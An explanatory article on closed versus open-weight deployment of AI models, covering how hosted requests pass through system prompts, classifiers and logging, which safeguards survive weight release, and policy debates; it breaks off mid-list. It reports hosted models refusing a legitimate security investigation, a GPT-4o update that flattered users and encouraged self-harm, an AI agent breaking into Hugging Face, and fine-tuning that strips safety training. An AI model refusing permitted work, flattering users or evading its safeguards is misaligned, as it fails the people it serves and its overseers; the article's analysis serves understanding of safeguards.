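# Closed deployment of advanced AI models: what keeping a model behind an interface makes possible, and who oversees it

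## What closed deployment is and how a hosted model answers a request

In closed deployment, the company that runs an artificial intelligence (AI) model, called the provider, keeps the model on its own computers, and the public sends requests and reads answers through an interface. *AI governance challenges part 2*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), defines closed-source deployment as an arrangement in which users cannot examine, alter or copy the model and can reach it only through a front end such as a chat window. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all work this way.

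The provider mainly withholds the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns a request into an answer. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without asking permission, and can train it further to change its behavior. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download.

Companies and researchers disagree about whether withholding a model's weights makes AI safer. Many argue that safeguards work only while the provider controls the model. Critics say closed deployment hides a model's faults and concentrates power in a few firms. Others would accept closed models if independent inspectors could examine them. These positions all depend on what a provider can see and change while it hosts a model, which is largely a technical matter.

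### Between internal models and open weights

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release: fully closed, gradual or staged access, hosted access, cloud or API access, downloadable, and fully open. An API (application programming interface) lets other software send requests to the model without a person typing into a chat window.

*PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, groups models into four categories. "Closed Development" covers models that only staff and a few outside testers can use. "Restricted API and Hosted Access" covers models that customers reach through a controlled interface, without "direct possession of the model", which is closed deployment in CFG's sense. "Open Access" begins when the developer publishes the weights.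 The fourth category, "Research Release", describes a purpose (showing a concept or technique) more than a level of access.

The labels can mislead, because a cross-reference in Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a checklist for hosted frontier models, uses "Closed Deployment" for internal models that are never released to the public. The two categories are easier to tell apart by their recommended safeguards. Partnership on AI asks for security, evaluation and adversarial testing for internal models, and for hosted models it adds terms of use, identity checks, content filtering, monitoring, and rules for taking a model out of service. These additions make sense only once a model has outside users, and most of them work only while those users have to go through the provider to reach the model.

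Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Z.AI, the Chinese developer that wrote the framework with the social enterprise Concordia AI, took its GLM-5.3 model through several stages of the scale in 2026. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then broadened access and offered an API, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

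OpenAI worked out much of the present arrangement in public between 2019 and 2022. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only a much smaller version, citing concerns about malicious use (OpenAI, *Better language models and their implications*, 2019). It then released larger versions in stages and published the full weights nine months after the announcement, when OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". With the much stronger GPT-3, in June 2020, the company kept the weights and sold access through an API. OpenAI (2020) explained that the income would pay for research, that most organisations could not afford to run so large a model, and that the company could respond to misuse more easily if it controlled access. At first it admitted only approved customers and reviewed each application before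 it went live. ChatGPT, which OpenAI (2022) launched as a free research preview, opened a hosted model to the public, with a content filter built into the interface and a promise of regular updates. OpenAI continues to support both open and closed release. In a comment to the US government, OpenAI (2024) called open weights and hosted products both "tools for achieving beneficial AI", and it has since published the weights of another language model, gpt-oss-120b.

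### Four ways of using a hosted model

Users have the least control in a chat window. They choose what to type and which files to attach, and can often pick a model from a menu, but the provider decides nearly everything else.

An API also lets a developer write standing instructions for the model, send requests automatically and in bulk, and build the model into a product for people the provider has never dealt with. When OpenAI announced its API in 2020, it singled out open-ended applications, which let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt they like, as especially susceptible to misuse.

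Some providers also sell fine-tuning, which is further training on examples that the customer supplies. The provider runs the training and hosts the resulting variant, so the customer changes the weights without ever holding them. This fits poorly with CFG's definition, under which users cannot alter the model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues compromised the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, with as few as ten training examples and less than $0.20 in fees. The paper concludes that restricting open weights does not address the more fundamental vulnerability. That seems too strong, because a provider can decline to offer fine-tuning, screen the examples, or delete the variant afterwards, and it can do none of this once someone has downloaded the weights. Still, the result means that a model with open fine-tuning access is less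 closed than its label suggests.

An agent is a model whose output goes to other systems as commands. It may run a program, search a database or send an email, then read the result and decide on the next command. The user sets a goal and need not supervise each step. OpenAI's "dots", for example, are agents that run on its GPT-6 Astra model. In that model's system card, a safety report that accompanies a release, OpenAI states that with the right tools the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Agents are not a separate release category, because they can work through a chat application or an API. The provider sees whatever passes through the model, but not necessarily everything that happens on the machines where the agent acts.

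### The path of a request

Suppose a pharmacology student uploads a paper to Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, and asks how a toxin the paper describes binds to nerve cells. Several programs besides the model handle the request, and the student sees few of them. Providers publish only parts of their designs, and the order of the steps varies, but the main steps are common to the industry.

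The first step is to check the account. In a chat application, the student has already signed in and will notice this step only if the provider has suspended the account or the student has used up an allowance of requests. The provider can see who is asking and can limit or refuse service. If the student is using another company's product, built on an API, the provider may see only that company. OpenAI's *Safety checks* therefore recommends that developers send a stable code for each end user, scrambled so that it carries no personal information. OpenAI can then block one person without blocking the product's other users. The codes are optional, however, and the developer has to stop a blocked person from opening a new account.

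The provider, or a developer using its API, then adds a system prompt to every request. This is a set of instructions that might set a friendly tone or rule out certain subjects. The student does not see it. It is the easiest control to change, because the provider can rewrite it for all users at once without retraining the model. But it is a weak control. As CFG explains, the instructions and the user's words reach the model as a single combined text, and users can sometimes get the model to disregard the instructions.

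A classifier, or filter, then screens the request. Classifiers are smaller AI models that look for signs of a forbidden task. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes them as one of the company's core protections in biology. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, they run on every request and examine everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. The student's paper could therefore trigger a block even if the question would not.

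A block is quite likely here, because Anthropic has made its biology filter broad enough to catch a large share of questions in fields such as toxicology. By default, the request would then go to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5, as a fallback. The student would see a notice of the switch and a label on the answer, and the conversation would stay with Opus until the student changed it back. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no fallback. API customers have to set up fallbacks themselves, and until they do, a blocked request returns only a message that the model has stopped. The provider can retune a classifier without changing the main model. On August 6, 2026, Anthropic changed its biology classifier in its own applications, with the versions that Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell to follow.

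If the request passes, the model produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It may still decline, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests. This training changes the model's weights, whereas system prompts and classifiers leave them unchanged. For the first ChatGPT, people wrote sample conversations and ranked alternative answers, and OpenAI credited training on such rankings with substantially reducing harmful output. The student sees the text as it appears. The provider could also record the calculations inside the model, which users cannot inspect, and it decides which version of the model answers.

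Classifiers also check the answer. Anthropic's can stop a response after the student has started to see it. OpenAI may hold back the answer while it runs extra checks on a user it suspects of breaking its rules. The user notices a delay and, if the checks fail, sees no text.

Last, the provider may log the request, the answer and any warnings from the classifiers, though the user doesn't see this on the screen. The log lets the provider look for patterns across requests and act on them. For example, when an organisation's requests repeatedly cross OpenAI's high-risk thresholds, OpenAI returns errors and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it cuts off the organisation's access.

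Logging is the step that varies most between customers. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI keeps neither the prompts nor the answers of eligible API customers, and until recently its checks on their traffic could judge only one interaction at a time. It is now testing a system that looks across related interactions and, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the underlying text. Anthropic, by contrast, requires logs. Under *Your data*, OpenAI may exclude particular models from zero data retention.

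### What survives when the weights are public

Some of the protection on a hosted model lies outside the model itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Someone who obtained the weights would have the model without those safeguards.

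Researchers call offering a model through a controlled interface "structured access", a term that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits to Shevlane. While the model stays behind the interface, the provider can update filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the system down, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes. The table shows what happens to the main measures after a model is published.

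| Measure | While the provider hosts the model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model itself declines harmful requests | Survives in each copy, but further training can remove it |
| System prompt | The provider or developer adds instructions to every request | Removable: whoever runs the copy can replace or omit it |
| Classifiers | Separate models screen requests and answers | Removable: the developer can publish them too, but anyone can switch them off |
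| Logging | The provider can keep records and search them for patterns | Ceases for the developer |
| Account bans | The provider can cut off a person or an organisation | Cease: running a copy takes no account |
| Updates | The provider changes the model for everyone at once | Cease to be compulsory: users may keep the old version |
| Withdrawal | The provider can take the model out of service | Ceases: existing copies go on working |

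Refusal training is the only measure in the table that stays with a model when someone downloads its weights, and it is fragile. Developers have tried to make open models resist harmful retraining, but the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review of the research by an international group of experts, found that further training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse these protections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, and Tse and colleagues add that the largest open models take substantial computing power to retrain. These obstacles offer limited protection, because one competent team can remove the safeguards and upload the result for everyone else.

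Despite the rows marked as ceasing, a company that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers can still keep logs, ban accounts and run its own classifiers. But the developer can no longer require any of this, and a user who dislikes one host's rules can move to another or run the model privately. Classifiers published alongside the weights are also still of some use to honest businesses, which need a starting point for their own safety systems.

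The difference between hosted and open-weight models is clearest when a provider wants to withdraw one. A provider can restrict a hosted model to fewer uses, suspend it for repairs, or retire it for good, three options that the Partnership on AI distinguishes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then went back to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading over three million times a month when the paper was written.

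A developer who wants protection to last after publishing a model has to leave hazardous material out of the training data. Retraining cannot recover information the model never learned, although a user can still supply that information or train the model on it. The evidence for this filtering is mixed so far. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which it greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks, and another in which it was ineffective for gpt-oss.

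## The case for keeping models behind an interface

When GPT-3 was still the main example of a hosted language model, Shevlane (2022) argued in *Structured Access* that a developer who wants to prevent harm must both restrict how people use the system and stop them from undoing those restrictions by altering the system or building their own version. Careful safety training does much less to prevent harm if someone who downloads the model can reverse it.

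A developer can restrict how a model is used by changing the model itself or by controlling access to it. Shevlane gives the example of a company that does not want its language model to diagnose patients. The company could remove medical text from the training data, or vet customers and turn away anyone who plans to use the model for diagnosis. Vetting keeps the model's medical knowledge available to everyone else, but it fails if people can get the model another way.

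Some developers who worried about misuse tried publishing part of a system and holding back the rest. Shevlane thinks this rarely works for software, because users end up knowing either too little to run it or enough to do anything they like with it. Microsoft researchers, for example, worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they released it without the last piece of code it needed to produce any text. Only users who found a substitute for that code online could run the chatbot, and they could then use all of it. Shevlane puts OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in the same category, because the smaller versions were worse at everything, not just at writing fake news.

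Hosting avoids this problem because people can use a model without learning how to rebuild it. Shevlane compares the arrangement to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. A closer parallel is a laboratory that prints DNA to order, which screens each order and sends the customer the DNA but keeps the machine.

### Why Shevlane prefers the cloud

Developers can also try to protect a model that runs on the user's own hardware. They can encrypt the weights, require a licence key, or design the model so that further training ruins it. Some products, such as self-driving cars, have to run the model locally because they cannot count on an internet connection. But Shevlane calls such protection an "uphill struggle", because the user controls the computer and the developer cannot see what happens on it.

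Users of a cloud service have no copy of the model to alter. The developer can also set rules that would be hard to build into a model. OpenAI sorted uses of GPT-3 into those it considered generally safe (such as extracting keywords), those it banned (such as spam), and those it judged case by case (such as writing social media posts). It could enforce these rules by monitoring what customers did, and change the rules as it learned more. Capping the number of requests per user also hinders distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the answers of an existing one.

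Shevlane also meant the scheme to support outside research. When Shevlane's summary, *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, appeared, researchers had already studied GPT-3's truthfulness and biases through the ordinary API. Shevlane wanted developers to go further and run outsiders' analysis code on their models, returning only the results. Developers could also share versions saved earlier in training, so that researchers could see how abilities developed, and give researchers logins with deeper access than customers get. It was unclear how much of a model's inner workings outsiders could examine before they knew enough to copy it. Companies that host models aren't obliged to offer any of this, and Shevlane suggested that governments could require a minimum.

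### Four powers that hosting preserves

A provider that hosts its model can observe how people use it, refuse particular users, repair safeguards after release, and withdraw the model.

Observation matters most for harms that are hard to test for in advance. OpenAI gives influence operations as an example in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and expects monitoring after release to work better against them than evaluations beforehand. This is plausible, because a single political post looks much the same whether a citizen or a covert campaign asked for it, but a campaign is easier to recognize when one account asks for a thousand posts. Usage records also show providers what people are attempting. The Decoder reports that AI companies know from these records that people are already trying to use closed models for cyber and biological attacks.

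Developers that release a model's weights can restrict its use through a licence, but this is a weaker control than being able to refuse users. Meta's terms prohibited military uses of its open-weight models, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites allegations that the models were used for military purposes anyway, and concludes that licences offer little practical security once the weights are public. A developer that hosts its model can enforce its terms and give different users different amounts of access. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, includes identity checks and tiered access among its members' common safeguards.

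Repair may be the most important of the four, because developers do not know how to build safeguards that hold from the start. The Forum acknowledges that rewording a request can get past refusal training, and that modest retraining may restore knowledge a developer has tried to remove. It reports that developers currently rely more on measures they can apply after release.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, estimated how much dangerous capability refusal training suppresses. They removed the safeguards from open-weight models in two families, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5, and compared them with the originals. They scored each version by multiplying its rate of compliance with dangerous requests by its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about related knowledge. The gap in scores widened as the models got larger. The score is a rough proxy, since the researchers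 knew of no test that pairs realistic dangerous requests with expert answers. Both model families are also now old. But the trend makes sense, because a larger model can answer more accurately, so removing its refusals does more damage.

Modification also undermines safety testing. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that a developer tests one version of a model, but people who download it may run altered versions that nobody has tested.

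The case for keeping the power to withdraw a model rests on the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that by the time people understand a technology's effects, they can no longer reverse them. Hosting a model partly avoids this problem because the provider can release it, see what happens, and then narrow or end access, as OpenAI did when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o. Releasing a model in stages has a similar advantage. Tse and colleagues note that it lets developers and defenders watch how people adopt the model before the next stage.

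### How companies put the argument now

In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies then signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict open weights. Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

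Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a post that open-weight models may pose a higher risk than closed ones because developers have little ability to apply guardrails or monitor use, and cannot withdraw the models. He disputes the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example is biology, where an attacker with a capable model might work quickly, while defenders would need years to develop and distribute countermeasures. Yet he opposes banning American companies from using open-weight models, since those companies are unlikely to be the attackers, and he calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He would require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and use the results to judge whether open ones are riskier.

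OpenAI signed the letter, but it makes much the same argument about its own open models. It warned in the model card for gpt-oss that determined attackers could retrain the models to get past refusals, and that it could not then add protections or revoke access. For the models it hosts, the company relies partly on blocking and monitoring, as it explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The monitoring now covers most internal and external uses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Both companies therefore accept open weights in some cases, and their dispute is largely about which models are too dangerous to publish.

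### A simple model of irreversibility

A little arithmetic shows how much these powers could be worth. The model below is a deliberate simplification.

Suppose that publishing a model's weights would lead to misuse that does harm *h* each month, counting only harm beyond what existing tools already make possible, which researchers call marginal risk. If the company hosts the model instead, a share *q* of that harm still gets past the safeguards until the company repairs them after *t* months. After *L* months, an equally capable model becomes available elsewhere, and hosting no longer prevents any of this harm.

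Publishing would cause harm of *hL* over those *L* months, and hosting would cause *hqt*. Closure therefore avoids the difference, *h*(*L* − *qt*), as long as the company repairs the leak before the rival model arrives. If the company never repairs it, the leak lasts all *L* months and closure avoids *h*(1 − *q*)*L*.

| Case | *L* (months) | *q* | *t* (months) | Harm avoided, in months of open misuse |
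|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly strong safeguards, quick repair | 6 | 0.2 | 1 | 5.8 |
| Same safeguards, no repair | 6 | 0.2 | never repaired | 4.8 |
| Weak safeguards, quick repair | 6 | 0.8 | 1 | 5.2 |
| Weak safeguards, no repair | 6 | 0.8 | never repaired | 1.2 |
| Fairly strong safeguards, fast rivals | 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.8 |

A host can make up for weak safeguards by repairing them quickly. A host whose safeguards let through 80% of the harm, but who fixes them within a month, does better than one whose safeguards let through 20% indefinitely. But a host can avoid at most *L* months of harm.

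People who disagree about closed deployment often disagree about these three numbers. The value of *q* depends on whether filters stop skilled and determined people. Because *q* is a share of harm rather than of requests, it could still be high for a filter that blocks 99% of forbidden requests if the remaining 1% come from the most dangerous users.

The value of *t* depends on how soon the provider notices misuse and on whether the repair lasts. Misuse is harder to notice when the provider keeps no logs. If each repair takes a month and users find a new way around the safeguards a month later, the safeguards fail half the time, and the figure for the first case in the table falls from 5.8 months to 5.4.

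*L* depends on how fast competitors catch up and whether anyone steals the weights or distills the model first. Six months is a reasonable starting estimate, at least in cybersecurity, where the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found in July 2026 that leading open-weight systems matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier.

However, a single value of *L* hides differences between users. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives each group its own rate *λ* of finding a substitute, so the chance that a member still lacks one after *T* years is *e*^(−*λT*). With Commey's illustrative rates, 39% of sophisticated attackers would still lack a substitute after one year, compared with 50% of ordinary defenders. Opportunists, who would misuse a model only if it were easy to get, have a rate near zero, so almost all of them would still lack one.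 Closure is therefore most useful against opportunists, and it can delay defenders more than it delays the most capable attackers.

Commey compared hosting with three alternatives under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Hosting was the best policy in 18% of them, and open weights with safeguards was best most often, at 44%. But hosting's share rose from 2.5% in the quarter of cases with the least opportunistic misuse to 38% in the quarter with the most. These figures depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. They suggest that the case for closure should be made model by model, and is strongest where many people would do serious harm if access were easy.

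The simple model also leaves out the harm of blocking legitimate users. When an AI agent broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, commercial models refused to analyse the evidence because it contained real attack commands. The response team finished the analysis with an open-weight model on its own machines.

The model also leaves out what happens after *L* months, when the harm may begin anyway. A delay has lasting value only if defenders use it. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average to put protections in place and attackers need three months to find a substitute. A one-year head start then gives the defenders only an 11% chance of finishing first. This is a problem for Amodei's argument about biology, because a lead of a few months will not be enough if defences take years to build.

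### The profit objection

Companies also close models to make money. Shevlane conceded that OpenAI's decision to host GPT-3 was partly commercial, and Commey says a provider gains subscription income, dependent customers, usage data, and control over products built on the model. The provider gains these whether or not closure makes anyone safer, so a company's decision to keep a model closed is poor evidence that the model is dangerous, and the company may well restrict access more than the public interest requires.

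But the motive does not decide whether the safeguards work. A filter can block a request for help with a weapon whether the company installed it to protect the public or its revenue. Companies can also have commercial motives for openness. Meta acknowledges that it benefits when others build on its Llama models, and Commey notes that a company can use open release to undercut a competitor's product while other people bear the harm from misuse.

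Profit matters more for how hard a company tries to prevent misuse. Strict filters annoy paying customers and banning accounts reduces income, so a company may tolerate a higher *q* or a longer *t* than it should. Shevlane suggested that a government or an independent body could set standards for what a provider may offer and to whom, much as the law forbids shops to sell alcohol to children. In Shevlane's view, publishing the weights would let each person use the model but give them no say over how others use it, so it would not distribute this power over the rules.

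## The case that closed access hides faults and concentrates power

Advocates of open weights argue that closed deployment gives a few companies too much power and provides less safety than those companies suggest. The most prominent recent statement of this view is Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Anthropic declined to sign in July. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by August 3.

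Some of the letter's signatories have an obvious interest in open models. Shepard (2026) points out that wider use of these models could increase chip sales for firms like Nvidia. Google and OpenAI are more surprising signatories, since both still depend on selling access to closed models (Axios, *Anthropic's lonely island*, 2026). But the main arguments predate the letter, and most of them appear in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), a paper led by researchers at Princeton and Stanford.

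### Who sets the rules

The company that hosts a closed model decides on its own what the model may do. Kapoor and colleagues compare this power to that of social media platforms, because people increasingly get information and communicate through AI models. Anthropic, for example, decides which toxicology questions its strongest public model will answer, and a university cannot set a different rule for its students unless Anthropic agrees. With an open-weight model, the university could set the rule itself.

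Closure also concentrates economic power. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 cloud prices. A start-up that builds on the published weights avoids that expense. The letter's signatories expect the resulting competition to spread to chips, cloud services and applications.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* applies the argument to countries. It cites research from 2024 that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered GPUs, the chips that run most advanced models. The United States had roughly three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. A government without such chips cannot train an advanced model, but it can download a smaller one and adapt it on ordinary servers. Tse and colleagues add that open weights make it easier to adapt models to languages that commercial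 providers neglect.

But publishing weights redistributes only part of this power. Kapoor and colleagues concede that it is unlikely to reduce the power of the few companies that supply chips and computing. People who rely on open models also need some company to keep publishing new ones. Shevlane's objection still applies, because the power to set a model's rules goes to users and not to the people they might harm, such as someone whose photograph a stranger turns into a sexual image.

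### Inspection and repair

The letter's signatories warn that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They compare open weights to open-source software, which they say became more secure because many people could examine it.

Some research needs the weights. Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model, which an ordinary API does not reveal. Other studies need a model without its safety filters. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a 2022 project that simulated human behavior online, including toxic speech, which most closed models would have suppressed. Companies also regularly retire hosted models, and then nobody can repeat the experiments that used them. Tse and colleagues note that open weights let testers attack a model with the same tools real attackers would have. Critics of unrestricted release accept much of this. Casper and colleagues,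 for example, credit the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier.

Open weights are less informative than open source code. A programmer can read source code and find the faulty line, but weights are billions of numbers with no explanation attached. To learn where a bias came from, researchers would also need the training data, which most developers of open models do not publish. The weights do not show how people are using a model or whom it has harmed. Kapoor and colleagues therefore treat open weights as making some kinds of transparency possible without guaranteeing them.

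Kapoor and colleagues worry about monoculture, in which many products depend on one model and share its flaws. They compare it to Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that exposed huge numbers of computers because so many relied on similar processors. Open models are easier to customize, so products built on them may fail in more varied ways. But Tse and colleagues warn that a few popular open models can spread flaws in the same way, and that, unlike a fix to a hosted model, a fix to an open one reaches only the developers who choose to install it. Users who can repair an open model can also strip its safeguards cheaply, and nobody can recall the copies they share.

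On balance, the argument against closed access is stronger for finding faults than for fixing them. Research access of the kind Shevlane proposed could meet part of the need without publication of the model, but the provider would still choose who can examine the model and which parts they can examine.

### Depending on someone else's service

A business that builds on a hosted model risks the provider raising its prices, retiring the model or quietly changing it. Governments can interrupt the service too. In June 2026 the Trump administration blocked the distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fortune (2026). A downloaded model keeps working whatever happens to the company that made it.

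Open weights also let users run a model on their own computers. Hospitals and banks often cannot send confidential records to an outside company, and some sites have no reliable internet connection. Kapoor et al. and Tse et al. both count local use among the main benefits of open weights.

The best-known example is the break-in at Hugging Face, where hosted models refused to help the investigators. The investigators instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, to work through a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agent in hours, when such work would usually take days. Running the model in-house also meant that neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left the company's systems, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's chief adviser on AI, concluded that the hosted models' guardrails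 "actually impaired defensive security".

Hugging Face itself was more careful. It described the episode as "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", although its business is sharing open ones, and advised defenders to have a vetted model ready on their own machines. Of the two benefits it reported, keeping data in-house counts more against closure, because using a hosted model means sending the data to someone else. A provider could more easily fix the other problem, filters that block genuine investigators, by recognizing those investigators and relaxing the filters for them.

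The main drawback of running models locally is that the same privacy protects attackers. Hugging Face does not know whether its attacker used an open-weight model or got around the safeguards on a hosted one, so the case does not show which kind helps attackers more. Companies that host open models for customers could help developers spot misuse on their services, but not on private machines.

### Measuring marginal risk

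The case for keeping a model closed weakens if people can already do the same harm by other means. An open model that explains something about a virus adds little danger if an encyclopedia explains it equally well. Kapoor and colleagues built a six-step framework for measuring how much danger an open model adds, and applied it to automated vulnerability detection, which uses software to find security flaws in other software.

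| Step | What the analyst establishes | Kapoor and colleagues' answer in early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | What the misuse is, who would attempt it, and with what resources | Individual hackers, small groups or states search for flaws to exploit |
| 2. Existing risk | How much of this danger exists without open models | Attackers already have automated tools, some of them free |
| 3. Existing defences | How society already protects itself | Defenders search for flaws first, pay outsiders to report them, and layer their protections |
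| 4. Marginal risk | What open models add to the danger, given steps 2 and 3 | The researchers knew of no attackers who had succeeded at this with an open model |
| 5. New defences | How easily defenders could adapt | Defenders can use the same models, and they have better access to their own systems |
| 6. Uncertainty | Which assumptions the answer depends on | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and use them, and AI does not tip the balance sharply towards attack |

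They concluded that the marginal risk was low. In the fourth step, which also compares open release with hosting, they doubted that a host could reliably identify misuse, since attackers and defenders ask for the same thing. Hugging Face's experience supports this.

The framework does not always favour openness. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to sexual images of real people made without consent and found considerable marginal risk. Photo-editing software had long made such images possible, but users could adapt open image models to depict a particular person, and non-experts could then use the adapted models on a phone or laptop. Companies hosting image models could at least block such requests.

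The answer on vulnerability detection is now less reliable because the assumptions in the sixth step have become doubtful. Models such as GPT-6 Astra can now find and exploit unknown flaws, and open models are only months behind. Defenders may still have the advantage, but an analyst would have to show that again. The framework remains useful for identifying which parts of the old answer need new evidence.

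Kapoor and colleagues also used the framework to check seven earlier studies of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. This was a fair criticism of researchers who had asserted that open models were dangerous without comparing them to anything. But the failure of a study to demonstrate extra risk does not show that open models are safe. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that the framework does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of.

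Each release also changes the baseline for judging the next. If every new open model raised the risk of some attack by 5% over what was already available, each would look acceptable on its own, but after ten releases the risk would be 63% higher than at the start. Tse and colleagues recognize this problem and recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend as well as each model.

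### Whether restriction drives use underground

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (April 2026) argues that restricting open models can increase risk. If people lose access and have no supervised alternative, they may turn to unapproved tools, smuggled chips, or providers beyond the reach of Western regulators. Their activity, which could have been audited, then becomes impossible to audit.

The evidence for this is indirect. The paper cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. It also cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips past US export controls. Both cases show that people evade restrictions, but neither concerns a restriction on publishing weights. Employees can still find banned tools online, whereas a model that its developer never publishes can't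 circulate underground unless someone steals or copies it. Users who go elsewhere may have to settle for a weaker model. That is a loss for people doing ordinary work, but the restriction is meant to have that effect on people planning attacks.

The paper would leave weights open and put the controls into the chips that train and run the models. It proposes three initial rules:

- Chips would produce a signed record of every training run above a set size.
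- The most capable models would run only on verified installations, which would prevent unauthorized copying.
- Chips would report regularly that they were following the rules, and would lose some of their abilities if they stopped.

An international body, loosely modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would oversee the system. The paper acknowledges that the plan needs the cooperation of very few manufacturers, chiefly Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC, and that older chips without these features would stay in use for years. The proposal therefore offers little protection for models that developers publish now. It would also move some control from the companies that host models to whoever governs the chips, which fits poorly with the aim of dispersing power.

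### Official positions since 2024

The US government adopted marginal risk as its test in July 2024. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, had received 332 comments on whether to restrict open weights. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), found the evidence insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. NTIA recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence, including how quickly open models matched closed ones, and be ready to act. It also acknowledged that waiting had a weakness, because evidence of a serious danger might arrive only after a developer had built or released the model.

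Two years later, the Trump administration went further in favour of open models. On August 4, 2026, it showed leading AI companies a framework for voluntary government testing of advanced models before release. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the framework exempts open-weight models from American companies. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reports in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that it covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities, though open models might face review later if they make a breakthrough. The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

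The exemption is defensible while open models lag behind closed ones, because the government will usually have seen a dangerous ability in a closed model first. But it gets the risk backwards, because it excuses open models, which a company cannot withdraw, from the tests requested for closed models, which it can. The NTIA had wanted more evidence about both kinds of model.

American policy also depends on where a model comes from. In July, PPC Land reported that some officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. By September, Congress was advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). Industry continues to press for access, and in December the Business Software Alliance made that case to lawmakers, partly on grounds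 of cost (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026). The European Union's AI Act exempts open models from some of its obligations, and TC260, a Chinese standards body, recommends that developers and open-source communities define prohibited uses and security duties more clearly.

### Limits that advocates accept

Few advocates of openness would publish everything. Kapoor and colleagues consider it impractical to stop the spread of general image models, but they support crackdowns on versions tailored to make nonconsensual sexual images. The letter's signatories admit that open weights "carry real and distinct risks", since modified copies are hard to trace or reverse. They oppose prohibition and want protections tied to demonstrated harms.

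Tse and colleagues go much further in their framework of November 2026, although Z.AI, which helped write it, publishes its own leading models. They sort models into three zones:

- **Green:** the developer may publish the weights, provided that the risk stays acceptable even after someone maliciously retrains the model.
- **Yellow:** the developer restricts or stages the release, for example by admitting vetted researchers or offering an API first.
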